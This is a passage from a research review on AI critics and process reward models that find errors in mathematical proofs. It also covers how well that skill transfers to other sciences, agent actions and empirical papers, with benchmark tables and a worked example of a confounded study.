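| FARE-20B, *Hard2Verify* | 28.5 / 76.2 | 28.3 / 87.3 | 37.3 / 81.0 |

VerifySteer improved both accuracies in three of the four cases, using between a seventh and a quarter of the computation that voting needed. FARE-20B gained most, although it correctly accepted only two more of the 42 clean solutions. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, VerifySteer raised one accuracy at the expense of the other. Its balanced F1 there was higher than voting's (33.4 against 31.2), but a user who wants reliable objections would prefer voting. If half the solutions were faulty, voting would locate about 2.4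 first errors for every clean solution it flagged, while VerifySteer would locate 0.9.

Steering can improve both accuracies because the probe adds a second judgment of the solution. The method needs labeled data, and Zhou and colleagues used about 11,000 solutions with automatic step labels to build the directions and train the probe. It also requires access to hidden states, which providers of closed models do not normally give.

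### Splitting a proof into self-contained parts

A critic may also miss an error because the relevant facts are scattered through a long proof. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite the proof before it is checked, a method they call Pseudo-Formalization. The rewritten proof consists of modules in ordinary mathematical language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. Modules may use each other's conclusions, but not circularly. They instruct the model not to repair mistakes, and a separate check compares each module with the original text.

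The critic then checks the modules one at a time, assuming that any other module a proof relies on is correct. In one Olympiad solution, a proposition showed that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. The proof of a later lemma used the proposition as though it showed that all non-zero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. With the proposition and the lemma's argument side by side, the critic detected the mismatch.

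Close checking produces complaints about typos, harmless ambiguities and faults introduced by the rewriting. Another model, the calibrator, compares the complaints with the original steps and decides which steps are wrong. It can follow a stricter or looser standard, so users can adjust strictness at this stage too. The whole process runs several times, and a step counts as wrong if any run flags it.

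On *Hard2Verify*, with GPT-5.4 mini in every role, eight runs of Pseudo-Formalization and eight direct readings of the original proofs each caught roughly 90 per cent of the wrong steps. The 28 per cent reduction in false flags reported earlier is therefore an improvement and not just greater leniency. If the direct readings had a precision of 70 per cent, for example, that reduction would raise it to about 76 per cent. Across different numbers of runs, Pseudo-Formalization gave a better combination of step-level precision and recall than direct reading.

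Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Result on *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|
| No check that the rewriting is faithful | Slightly worse than the full method, at about three quarters of the cost |
| Rewritten proof judged in a single call | Better than direct reading, worse than the full method |
| Complaints accepted without the calibrator's judgement | Worse than direct reading |
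| Original steps judged one at a time, with the whole solution in view | More cautious, and needed six runs to match the recall of one direct reading |
| Original steps judged one at a time, without the rest of the solution | Worse still on both precision and recall |

The rewriting helps even when the critic reads the result in one go, and splitting up the original text does not produce the same benefit. The third row shows how much the method depends on the calibrator, which discards trivial complaints, grades every original step again, and can report errors that the module checks missed. Part of the method's advantage may therefore come from adding a second critic that starts with a list of suspected errors.

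### Adding formal proof evidence

A critic's strictness plays no part in checking proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, because a computer program checks every inference. The difficulty is translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. Wang and colleagues describe two ways a valid Lean proof can mislead.

A Lean check may prove too large a claim. If a solution argues from A to B and then from B to C, a Lean proof that A implies C doesn't show that either step is valid, and a capable prover may find such a proof even when one of the steps is wrong. The translation into Lean may also change the meaning. It can add an assumption, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion, and Lean will then verify a statement that isn't in the solution.

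FaithSieve tries to avoid both problems. A language model splits the solution into small inferences and rates how suspicious each one is. The system selects the earliest suspicious inference and up to six before it, and turns each into an explicit claim. A calculator program checks pure arithmetic. For other claims, one model writes a Lean statement and another scores how well its premises, conclusion and logical direction match the original claim. Only statements that pass this check go to a prover, which tries to prove either the claim or its negation. If the prover runs out of time, the result counts as inconclusive, because failing to find a proof does not make a claim false.

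One example shows how narrow the resulting evidence is. A solution derived 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14, then concluded that *a* = 4/3. Lean proved that *a* cannot be 4/3. Wang and colleagues give the correct value as 4/5, but this is also wrong, since adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so *a* = 8/5. Their error doesn't affect the Lean proof, which only rules out 4/3.

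The team tested FaithSieve on two sets of GPT-4o proofs that doctoral students in mathematics had labelled. The results below use GPT-5.4 as the underlying model.

| Test set | Method | First error or "correct" exactly right | Correct proofs rejected | Faulty proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style | Direct judgement | 72.3% | 33 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| Olympiad-style | FaithSieve | 81.4% | 14 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
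| University-level | Direct judgement | 75.0% | 22 of 130 | 4 of 70 |
| University-level | FaithSieve | 84.5% | 9 of 130 | 6 of 70 |

On the Olympiad-style proofs, FaithSieve removed more than half of the false alarms without missing any more faulty proofs. On the university-level proofs, it raised 13 fewer false alarms and accepted only two more faulty proofs.

Without the gate, formal evidence made the critic less accurate. On the Olympiad-style set, the version with no formal evidence was exactly right on 73.4 per cent of proofs, while the version that let doubtful translations through scored 70.9 per cent. The gate is still far from reliable. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and judged 20 unfaithful to the original claim, and the gate had accepted 13 of those 20. The faults it missed included added assumptions, weakened conclusions and trivially true claims.

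FaithSieve also needs far more computation than direct judgement. In a test on 50 problems with GPT-5.4, it used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many. On the 200 BIG-Bench Mistake solutions, FaithSieve with Qwen3.5-9B was exactly right 61.0 per cent of the time, ten points more than the vote over 241 direct readings, which used about the same number of tokens. A system that split up the solutions and debated suspected errors in ordinary language reached 55.5 per cent with 83 per cent of the tokens.

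These comparisons leave out a single critic with room to reason at length, an approach that had worked for gpt-oss-20B. The direct judge had to reply with only "correct" or a step number, and in the university-level and BIG-Bench tests its output could not exceed 64 tokens. A critic allowed to reason longer might close part of the gap with much less compute than FaithSieve uses.

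## Whether the skill carries over to research proofs and other subjects

Most results so far concern short solutions to set problems. Research papers are much longer, and in biology or law a wrong step may be a false fact instead of an invalid deduction.

A critic can do well on research proofs or in other subjects for reasons unrelated to its training on mathematics. A strong general model may judge both algebra and biology well without such training, and a technique devised for proofs, such as splitting them into parts, may also help with other texts. To show that training on mathematical step labels transfers, researchers must test the same model in another subject before and after the training. For a model that locates 30 per cent of the errors in legal arguments afterwards, the training helped if it located 20 per cent before, and did harm if it located 35 per cent.

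Many studies measure only how often a PRM chooses a right answer. Improvement on that measure is indirect evidence of better error-finding, because PRMs can rank differently on the two tasks.

### Errors that authors found in their own papers

Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench to test critics on research mathematics. It uses papers posted between 2023 and 2025 on arXiv, an online archive where authors can replace a paper and add a comment on what changed. The team searched for comments that mentioned fixing a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition, and checked the results by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. In one paper, a calculation in a lemma was wrong but the main results still held. In another, a proof left out one of the two equations that define a set, and the authors commented that they did not know whether the main result was true.

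The critic reads the whole paper and lists where it finds errors. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini both reading papers directly and using Pseudo-Formalization, their method of rewriting a proof as self-contained modules. After eight readings, each method still missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors and reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. Eight readings by the same model caught about 90 per cent of the wrong steps in the competition proofs of *Hard2Verify*, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because *Hard2Verify* also counts steps that inherit an earlier mistake.

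An unmatched report may still be correct, because authors may have corrected other errors silently or never noticed them. Suppose a critic makes six reports on a paper and one matches the known error. Its measured precision is one sixth, but if two of the other reports are also correct, its true precision is one half. Scoring by location also ignores the critic's reasons. And because every paper in the set has a known error, the test does not measure how often a critic would object to a sound paper.

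Pseudo-Formalization found more of the known errors than direct reading and made fewer unmatched reports. On 35 of the papers, it also did better than direct reading with both the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4. This is evidence that the method works on research papers as well as competition proofs. The results don't show whether training transfers, because the researchers did not train any models.

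### Proofs with referees' reports

The second new test, FirstProofGradingBench, records what is wrong as well as where. It uses proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research for AI systems to attempt. In its second round, two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs written by four systems. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. From the rest, they kept only proofs that every referee considered essentially flawless or that every referee thought needed major revision. This left 16 of the original 39 proofs. Thirteen of the 16 were flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total. In one error, the proof asserts without any calculation that a transformation reverses certain relations.

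A critic gets credit only if GPT-5.5 judges that its objection matches the referees' description. The critic was also GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting and with permission to look up cited definitions on the web. When it read the proofs directly once, it found 54 per cent of the errors, and 76 per cent of its reports matched an error. With Pseudo-Formalization, it found 66 per cent, or about three more of the 24 errors, and 77 per cent of its reports matched. Further readings raised the share found with Pseudo-Formalization to 71 per cent, or about one more error, but hardly helped direct reading.

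Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' lists as complete enough to count false reports directly. The lists are probably more complete than authors' comments, but a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to record every smaller one. Leaving out proofs on which referees disagreed probably removed some of the hardest cases for a critic. The set has only three correct proofs, far too few to estimate how often a critic reports errors in sound work.

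### How far scores fall outside mathematics

*LSR-Ben* applies the first-error test to 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five types of logical reasoning. The table compares average balanced F1 on this set and on *ProcessBench*. The benchmark's makers only prompted the general models and did not train them as critics.

| Model | Type | *ProcessBench* | *LSR-Ben* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | Mathematics PRM | 56.5 | 18.7 |
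| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematics PRM | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Mathematics PRM | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General model | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | General model | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, extended reasoning | General model | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Every model scored lower outside mathematics. Part of the drop may be because solutions are longer in *LSR-Ben*, averaging 13.7 steps against 7.1 in *ProcessBench*, so there are more places to go wrong. The PRMs lost much more than the general models. Qwen3-8B was 14 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on mathematics but 8 points ahead elsewhere. This suggests that much of the PRM's advantage is specific to mathematics, although Qwen3-8B is also a newer model. The comparison does not include the language models from which the PRMs were built, so it does not show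 whether training on mathematics helped them a little in other subjects, made no difference or did harm.

The PRMs and general models also made different mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted the first wrong step in 56.7 per cent of faulty solutions and flagged an earlier sound step in 16.6 per cent. For GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning, the figures were 18.1 and 41.7 per cent. The four best PRMs had the most trouble with false background knowledge, missing 67.2 per cent of such errors on average, compared with 50.5 per cent of logical errors.

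Other benchmarks extend step labels to further subjects. *MedPRMBench* (2026) covers medical reasoning, with 113,910 step labels and 14 types of error. Physicians reviewed the whole set. The paper describes MR-Ben, a 2024 benchmark, as a larger successor to early mathematical sets that still has only one category of error. Such benchmarks can show which subjects a critic is weak in, but measuring the effect of its training requires testing the untrained model on the same benchmark.

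### Trained PRMs and the models they started from

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for a method called FoVer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They trained two small language models on 40,000 steps, half from formal logic and half from formal proofs about grade-school word problems. Programs checked every step, so labeling required no human annotators or rollouts.

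Each PRM then chose the best of seven solutions to problems in ordinary language. The table gives the percentage of right answers on three groups of tasks that differ from the training data. In the language inference tasks, the solver judges whether one sentence follows from another. The college questions leave out mathematics, and the puzzles involve finding free time slots, tracking objects and sorting words. Other researchers trained the two RLHFlow PRMs from the same Llama model, using rollout labels on ordinary mathematical solutions.

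| PRM | Language inference | College questions | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 47.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 52.2 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 50.8 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
| FoVer, from Llama | 55.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 58.4 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| FoVer, from Qwen | 58.4 | 60.4 | 70.7 |

The Llama results are evidence of transfer. Training on mathematics or formal logic made the model better at choosing answers to language questions and, in two of three cases, to puzzles. It did not clearly help with college questions, which depend more on knowledge. The gains were smaller for models that started out stronger. None of the changes in Qwen's scores was statistically significant. On a partly different set of five tasks, training raised Llama's average from 75.3 to 80.8 per cent, but the newer Qwen3 4B's only from 86.5 to 87.2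 per cent.

These gains are in choosing answers. Kamoi and colleagues tested error-finding only on *ProcessBench*, where they measured the chance that a PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. It rose from 67.4 to 77.3 per cent for Llama and from 75.9 to 85.8 per cent for Qwen, so training on formal proofs helped the models find errors in informal mathematics. *LSR-Ben* later reported an average balanced F1 of 23.5 for the Qwen version outside mathematics, but gave no score for the untrained model.

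One example suggests that some skill at finding errors also carried over to the puzzles. A solution to a puzzle about when Sarah could have visited an art show chose 11am to 2pm, although a witness had seen her at the office then. The untrained Llama model scored this step 0.94, and the trained one scored it 0.06. Training also made the model stricter about harmless imprecision. When a solution rounded 245/45 to 5.44 in an intermediate step, training lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues warn that formal labels may make PRMs too strict, but they did not measure the rate of false alarms.

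### Adding other subjects to the training data

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics PRMs on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The researchers compared a majority vote with one in which each solution's vote was weighted by its PRM score. With a PRM trained on PRM800K, weighting raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry. It added less than half a point in biology, law, history and philosophy.

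They then built VersaPRM by training a mathematics PRM further on about 84,000 solutions from all these subjects. A larger Llama model, which could see the right answers, labelled the first wrong step in each. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the labels on 83 per cent of the solutions marked correct and 70 per cent of those marked faulty. Using VersaPRM's scores improved on ordinary voting by 7.9 points in law, 4.6 in biology and 4.3 in philosophy. But VersaPRM's training included questions in those subjects, so these gains do not show transfer from mathematics.

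Zeng and colleagues tested transfer more directly in two further experiments. In the first, they gave the multi-subject training to two models, only one of which had already been trained on the mathematical data in PRM800K. That earlier training improved results in mathematics but had no visible benefit in other subjects. In the second, they compared training on only the mathematical part of the new data with training on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The mixed sample gave better results outside mathematics and slightly better ones within it.

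All these results concern choosing answers, and none gives a rate of false alarms. On *LSR-Ben*, which tests error-finding, VersaPRM scored 34.1 and the Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K scored 18.7. However, the two PRMs have different base models, and the science questions in *LSR-Ben* come from the same collection as VersaPRM's training questions, so some questions may appear in both. VersaPRM still missed 69.6 per cent of errors of false knowledge, so training on more subjects had evidently not given it the facts it needed to recognize them.

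### Written checks in physics and programming

A verifier that reasons in writing might adapt to new subjects better than one that only outputs scores. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, which is a critic in this report's sense because it writes out its check of each step. They trained it on 1,000 written checks of solutions from PRM800K. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the checks, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict on every step matched the human label.

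ThinkPRM, which writes out its checks, helped select correct answers more often than a score-only process reward model that started from the same model and trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. The difference was 8 percentage points on 86 doctoral-level physics questions and 4.5 points on 200 programming problems, or about seven questions and nine problems. This suggests that written checking copes better with a new subject. It does not show how much the mathematical training helped, because the gains are not measured against the untrained model.

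Even a gain over the untrained model would need careful interpretation, because a critic that learns to give a usable verdict will score higher in any subject, whether or not it understands the errors better. On *ProcessBench*, the original reasoning models often gave no usable verdict because they repeated themselves until they ran out of space or solved the problem instead of checking the solution. Training on 1,000 examples greatly reduced these failures in most of the models, and the smallest one gained more than 70 points of F1. Khalifa and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates for the physics and programming tasks.

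### Learning to solve and learning to judge

Practice at solving problems could also improve a model's judgement of other work. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without step labels or an answer key. The model tried each problem several times, and the basic reward went to attempts that gave the most common answer. Some versions added a small bonus based on how the model's uncertainty about the next word changed during a solution.

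The researchers then tested the models on CriticBench, a collection of answers to reasoning questions. The critic must judge whether each answer is correct but does not have to locate any error.

| Training on the 30 problems | Verdict accuracy | F1 for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.76% | 62.76 |
| Basic reward | 66.76% | 61.65 |
| Basic reward plus uncertainty bonus | 68.00% | 63.23 |
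| Basic reward plus random bonus | 68.00% | 63.11 |

Gwak and Ritter present the third row as transfer from mathematics to criticism, but the experiment provides no good evidence that this training improved judgement. Accuracy was only 0.24 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, and a random bonus produced the same result. The basic reward on its own made the verdicts slightly worse. The experiment also provides little evidence about training on step labels, since the model never practised judging solutions.

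### Judging actions instead of deductions

AI agents take actions, such as searching the web, running programs or changing a customer's booking. An action can be a mistake even if everything the agent has written is true. In one example from *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent accepts a user's claim without using the available tool to check it. Some mistakes, such as deleting a file or sending an email to the wrong person, are also harder to undo than a bad line of algebra.

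*AgentProcessBench* contains 1,000 records of agents' work, with human labels on 8,509 steps. Each step receives +1 if it helps, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little progress, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The neutral label allows for exploration, such as opening a sensible web address and finding that the page no longer exists. Later steps that depend on a mistake also receive −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. Two annotators labelled each record and agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps.

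The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6 per cent of steps correctly, but it identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8 per cent of records. The second figure combines faulty and clean records, so it does not separate missed errors from false alarms. The two models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail both gave +1 too often. Neutral steps were hardest for both, probably because the value of a search may become clear only when the agent uses its result.

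Step labels also helped choose the best of eight attempts at a task. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning chose a successful attempt 56.6 per cent of the time when it looked only for one that seemed to succeed, and 64.2 per cent when it also compared the steps. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, in which case the gain would be four tasks.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the records and tested it on the other 200. The share of steps it labelled correctly rose from 55.3 to 74.6 per cent. This shows that training on step labels can also improve how a model judges actions, not just how it chooses answers. But the labels came from agent records, and the study did not test a critic trained on mathematics. The 1,000 records also cover only 200 tasks, each attempted by five models, so some test records may involve tasks that also appeared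 in training.

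## Whether the skill carries over to empirical research claims

No published study appears to have trained a critic on first-error labels from mathematics and then compared it with its untrained version on empirical papers. The available evidence is indirect and comes from tests of general models on research papers, a critic trained on reviews of papers, and a verifier trained on competition proofs.

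### A study with no false step before its conclusion

A critic of an empirical claim must judge whether the data support it. Suppose researchers offer a study-planning app to 400 students, and 200 choose to use it. Over a term, the users' average exam mark rises by 5.6 points and the other students' by 3.2. The researchers subtract correctly, run a suitable statistical test and conclude that the app raised marks by 2.4 points. They do not mention that some of the students also had a tutor.

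| | App users | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| With a tutor | 120 students, average gain 8 | 40 students, average gain 8 |
| Without a tutor | 80 students, average gain 2 | 160 students, average gain 2 |
| All | Average gain 5.6 | Average gain 3.2 |

Tutoring is a confounder here, a factor that differs between the groups and also affects the result. It accounts for the whole difference in results, and the app had no effect.

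This fault has no single natural location in the text. It comes from how the groups formed, which the methods section describes accurately, and it undermines a comparison in the results section, where the arithmetic is right. The false claim comes at the end of the reasoning, but readers see it first, in the abstract. Annotators could defend any of these places as the location of the error. A paper may also support one claim with several separate experiments, so the claim may still hold if one of them is faulty, whereas a proof fails if it depends on an invalid step.

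To find the fault, a critic would have to know from outside the paper that students who sign up for a planning app may differ from those who do not, and that tutoring can raise marks. In a competition problem, nearly everything a critic needs is in the problem or in standard mathematics.

The researchers' mistake is also an omission. The physics rules of Yeadon and colleagues do not count a missing justification as an error, so an annotator who followed them and had only the paper would have no reason to mark the claim about the app. If the annotator also had the tutoring data, they would mark the claim as false.

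Without those data, a critic can point out that the users may have been better supported or more motivated, but it cannot show that the app failed. A calculator was enough to confirm the error in the cosine solution, but settling this objection would take new data. A label for such an objection has to record how reasonable the doubt is.

A critic could also make true objections that don't affect the claim. It might point out a misprint in a table, or note that all the students attended one university, which limits how widely the result applies but doesn't cast doubt on whether the app raised these students' marks. *ProcessBench* gives credit for finding the first false step even if it is harmless, but in a critique of a paper, a list of such findings can make the one objection that matters hard to notice.

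### Which parts of the skill should survive

Checking arithmetic should carry over best, because it is the same task in both settings. A critic that recalculates a line of algebra can also recalculate an average, compare a percentage with its table or notice that two groups do not add up to the stated total, all without outside knowledge.

The skill of tracking assumptions should carry over in part. A critic of proofs learns to check that a theorem's conditions hold before the author uses it. Similarly, the comparison of app users with other students is valid only if the groups would have made similar progress without the app. The habit of looking for conditions may transfer, but recognizing this one and judging whether it holds requires knowledge of how studies go wrong.

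Staying silent on sound work is the least certain of the three to carry over. Training on correct solutions teaches a critic that "no error" is an acceptable answer, and that lesson could carry over to empirical papers, but its threshold for objecting may not. Almost every empirical paper has some real weakness, so the critic must decide which weaknesses deserve mention. Training on correct proofs labeled −1, for "no error", gives it no practice at that.

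### Errors that authors acknowledged

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 known errors. They started from withdrawn papers and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it without outside material. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Models received each paper's full text and images and had to list every error with its location.

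OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1 per cent and a precision of 6.1 per cent, or about fifteen unmatched reports for every match. The models were from early 2025, and results differed greatly between types of error. The table shows the share of errors that a model found at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Equations and proofs (37 errors) | Duplicated figures (27 errors) |
|---|---|---|
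| o3 | 62.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 5% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | Below 5% | 33.3% |

The two models that were best at finding faulty mathematics found none of the duplicated images. Skill at checking proofs evidently does not carry over to every other kind of checking, though few people would expect practice at algebra to improve a visual task like spotting a reused image. SPOT provides much less evidence about faults like the one in the app study, because only two of its errors concern the set-up of an experiment and only four concern statistics.

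SPOT's precision, like other scores that rely on a list of known errors, does not measure how often a criticism is true, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, points out. Son and colleagues argue that real but unlisted errors are very unlikely. Experts examined the reports of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a few withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science and found only one such error, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram. This supports the argument for these two models, but a few papers are limited evidence about the whole set.

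A critic that is good at finding contradictions can raise false alarms on empirical papers. In one case, a paper on porous materials gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 M (moles per litre), while its recipes used the acid at 0.2 M. o3 reported an inconsistency, but both were right because the lower figures were for the final mixture and the higher one was for the acid before mixing. The paper did not include the calculation that connects them, because chemists would expect the dilution.

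Newer systems find far more of the mathematical errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The tool divides a paper into overlapping segments and gives the harder ones more computation. Separate agents examine each segment with access to the whole paper, and another agent merges their reports and uses web search to remove invented references. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2 per cent), while the tool, built on the same model, found 26 (89.7 per cent). In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

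Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside 21.1 per cent from the original study, but that was o3's recall across all of SPOT, including the duplicated figures, under a stricter grader. They infer that a single automated call for every new arXiv paper would have caught more than half of the errors in these retracted papers. That may be true, but the value of such a check would also depend on how many sound papers it flagged, and they give no false-alarm rate for the 26 papers.

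Two computer science conferences offered the tool to authors before submission, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Surveys of these authors provide some evidence about false alarms. At STOC, a theory conference where the tool checked only the mathematics, 55.8 per cent of 124 respondents considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. At ICML, a machine-learning conference where it also commented on experiments, confounding factors and missing comparisons, the figure was 64.8 per cent of 733. More than 90 per cent of each group still found the feedback mostly or very helpful, so they evidently tolerated many mistaken comments. In the ICML group, 31 per cent ran new experiments because of the feedback. This suggests the criticism of experiments was useful, but an author may run an extra experiment to satisfy future referees without believing the original was flawed.

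### Errors that researchers planted

Acknowledged errors are scarce, so other teams insert their own. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with papers accepted at ICML 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 identified a paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held. The same model then searched the altered paper for the error, and the team discarded any error the model found. This left 713 papers with one inserted error each. Human reviewers checked a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 valid.

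Five models then read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, starting with the most serious. GPT 5 did best. Its first passage contained the planted error in 9.0 per cent of papers, and at least one of its passages did in 39.1 per cent. An error could affect several parts of a paper, so a model received credit for pointing to any of them. The set has no unaltered papers, so there is no false-alarm rate.

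The discarding step lets readers compare types of error. They can use the counts before and after it to calculate how many errors each model found among those it had written. The models knew that someone had broken a claim, and they also chose the categories.

| Type of planted error | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or proof | 582 of 960 (61%) | 245 of 459 (53%) |
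| Core assumption | 645 of 1,476 (44%) | 385 of 614 (63%) |
| Implementation, such as training procedure | 52 of 157 (33%) | 29 of 74 (39%) |
| Incorrect or incomplete analysis | 118 of 353 (33%) | 47 of 139 (34%) |

Both models found more than half of the errors in algorithms and proofs, but only a third or slightly more of those in implementation and analysis. An earlier filter had removed errors that looked too easy. GPT 5 rejected about 96 per cent of its implementation errors and 74 per cent of its errors in algorithms and proofs, so the remaining implementation errors may have been unusually hard. Gemini's filter removed between 10 and 25 per cent of the errors in each of the four categories, so its figures allow a fairer comparison between categories.

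In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used newer models to compare types of error. They planted 357 errors, from subtle slips to blatant contradictions, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They also had every system review a clean copy of each paper. Their own system, Skepthical, runs code to check numbers and retrieves cited papers to check what authors attribute to them. The single models in the table followed a long set of reviewing instructions.

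| Reviewer and field | Mathematics | Numbers | General issues | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 75.6% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 18.2% |
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 73.8% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 57.8% |
| Skepthical, machine learning | 77.8% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 53.3% |

The general issues include conflicts between a paper's abstract and body, or between its methods and results. GPT-5.5 found these almost as often as errors in mathematics. Misrepresented citations, where the evidence lies outside the text, were much harder to find. Reading the cited papers helped in astrophysics but not in machine learning, probably because the models already knew more of the machine learning literature. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could also have retrieved papers from arXiv, but according to its records, it never did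 so for the astrophysics papers.

These results are weak evidence of how many errors the systems would find in ordinary papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers, notes that planted errors may not resemble real ones and that nobody knows how common each type is in empirical work. If confounded comparisons were ten times as common as wrong signs, a critic that caught only the wrong signs would be of little use, even if it did well on a test with equal numbers of each.

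### How many objections are true

Experts have to read a critic's objections to learn how often they are true. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, applied a checker based on GPT-5 to 2,500 published papers on AI. One model call looked for objective mistakes, and a second reviewed each reported mistake and removed those it considered false, much as a meta-verifier does. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and it reported none in only 19 papers.

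The researchers examined all 316 reports on 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2 per cent, leaving slightly less than one false report per paper. This figure is far higher than o3's 6.1 per cent on SPOT mostly because the two studies counted successes differently. In SPOT, a report had to match an error that the authors had already acknowledged, while Bianchi and colleagues accepted any real mistake, including a wrong cross-reference. They considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader. They chose the 60 papers from those with at least one report that the checker had rated as potentially serious, so the precision for other papers may differ.

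To measure how many errors the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0 per cent of them overall: 66.7 per cent of those in mathematics, 61.9 per cent in tables and figures, 55.9 per cent in text and 53.8 per cent in cross-references. With so few mistakes of each type, the checker could be equally good at finding all four and still produce these differences.

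Objections to mathematics were the least reliable in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. On the clean copies, 30 per cent of the leading systems' mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning were false, compared with 3 per cent of objections about general issues. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the objections were checked. A program with computer algebra assessed the mathematical objections, while a panel of language models assessed the general ones and may have accepted plausible but false complaints. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a critic is most trustworthy where it finds the most errors.

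Most of this evidence doesn't cover the kind of flaw found in the app study. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker not to comment on experimental design, and Zubeldia and colleagues excluded questions about missing controls and whether experiments were adequate, because such questions lack a clear right answer. Both choices make the scoring more reliable, but they exclude much of what separates an empirical claim from a proof.

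### A critic trained on reviews of papers

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) addresses these less clear-cut objections. It defines an objection as sound if it relies on correct premises about the paper or the field, and as substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. The complaint about the app study would be both, while a complaint about a misprint would be sound but not substantive.

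The training data come from 989 papers submitted between 2020 and 2023 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The team split the papers' human reviews into separate points and added points from reviews by GPT-5.2. People wrote 62.4 per cent of the resulting 23,215 points. GPT-5.4 then labelled every point.

| Label | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 27.1% |
| Sound but not substantive | 27.9% |
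| Not sound | 45.0% |

The last group combines 25.9 per cent that were clearly unsound with 19.1 per cent that GPT-5.4 could not classify as sound or unsound. A large undecided share is to be expected when objections express doubt. Most of the sound points that were not substantive concerned a main claim but did little to weaken it. By these labels, only about 12 per cent of the human points were both sound and substantive, compared with about half of GPT-5.2's. That difference may be partly real, but the judge, GPT-5.4, belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.2.

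Three doctoral students checked the labels by rating 226 points on seven papers. Their ratings of whether a point was both sound and substantive had an average correlation of 0.624 with GPT-5.4's and 0.597 with one another's. The model agreed with the students about as well as they agreed among themselves, but that agreement was only moderate, which limits how reliable any label of this kind can be.

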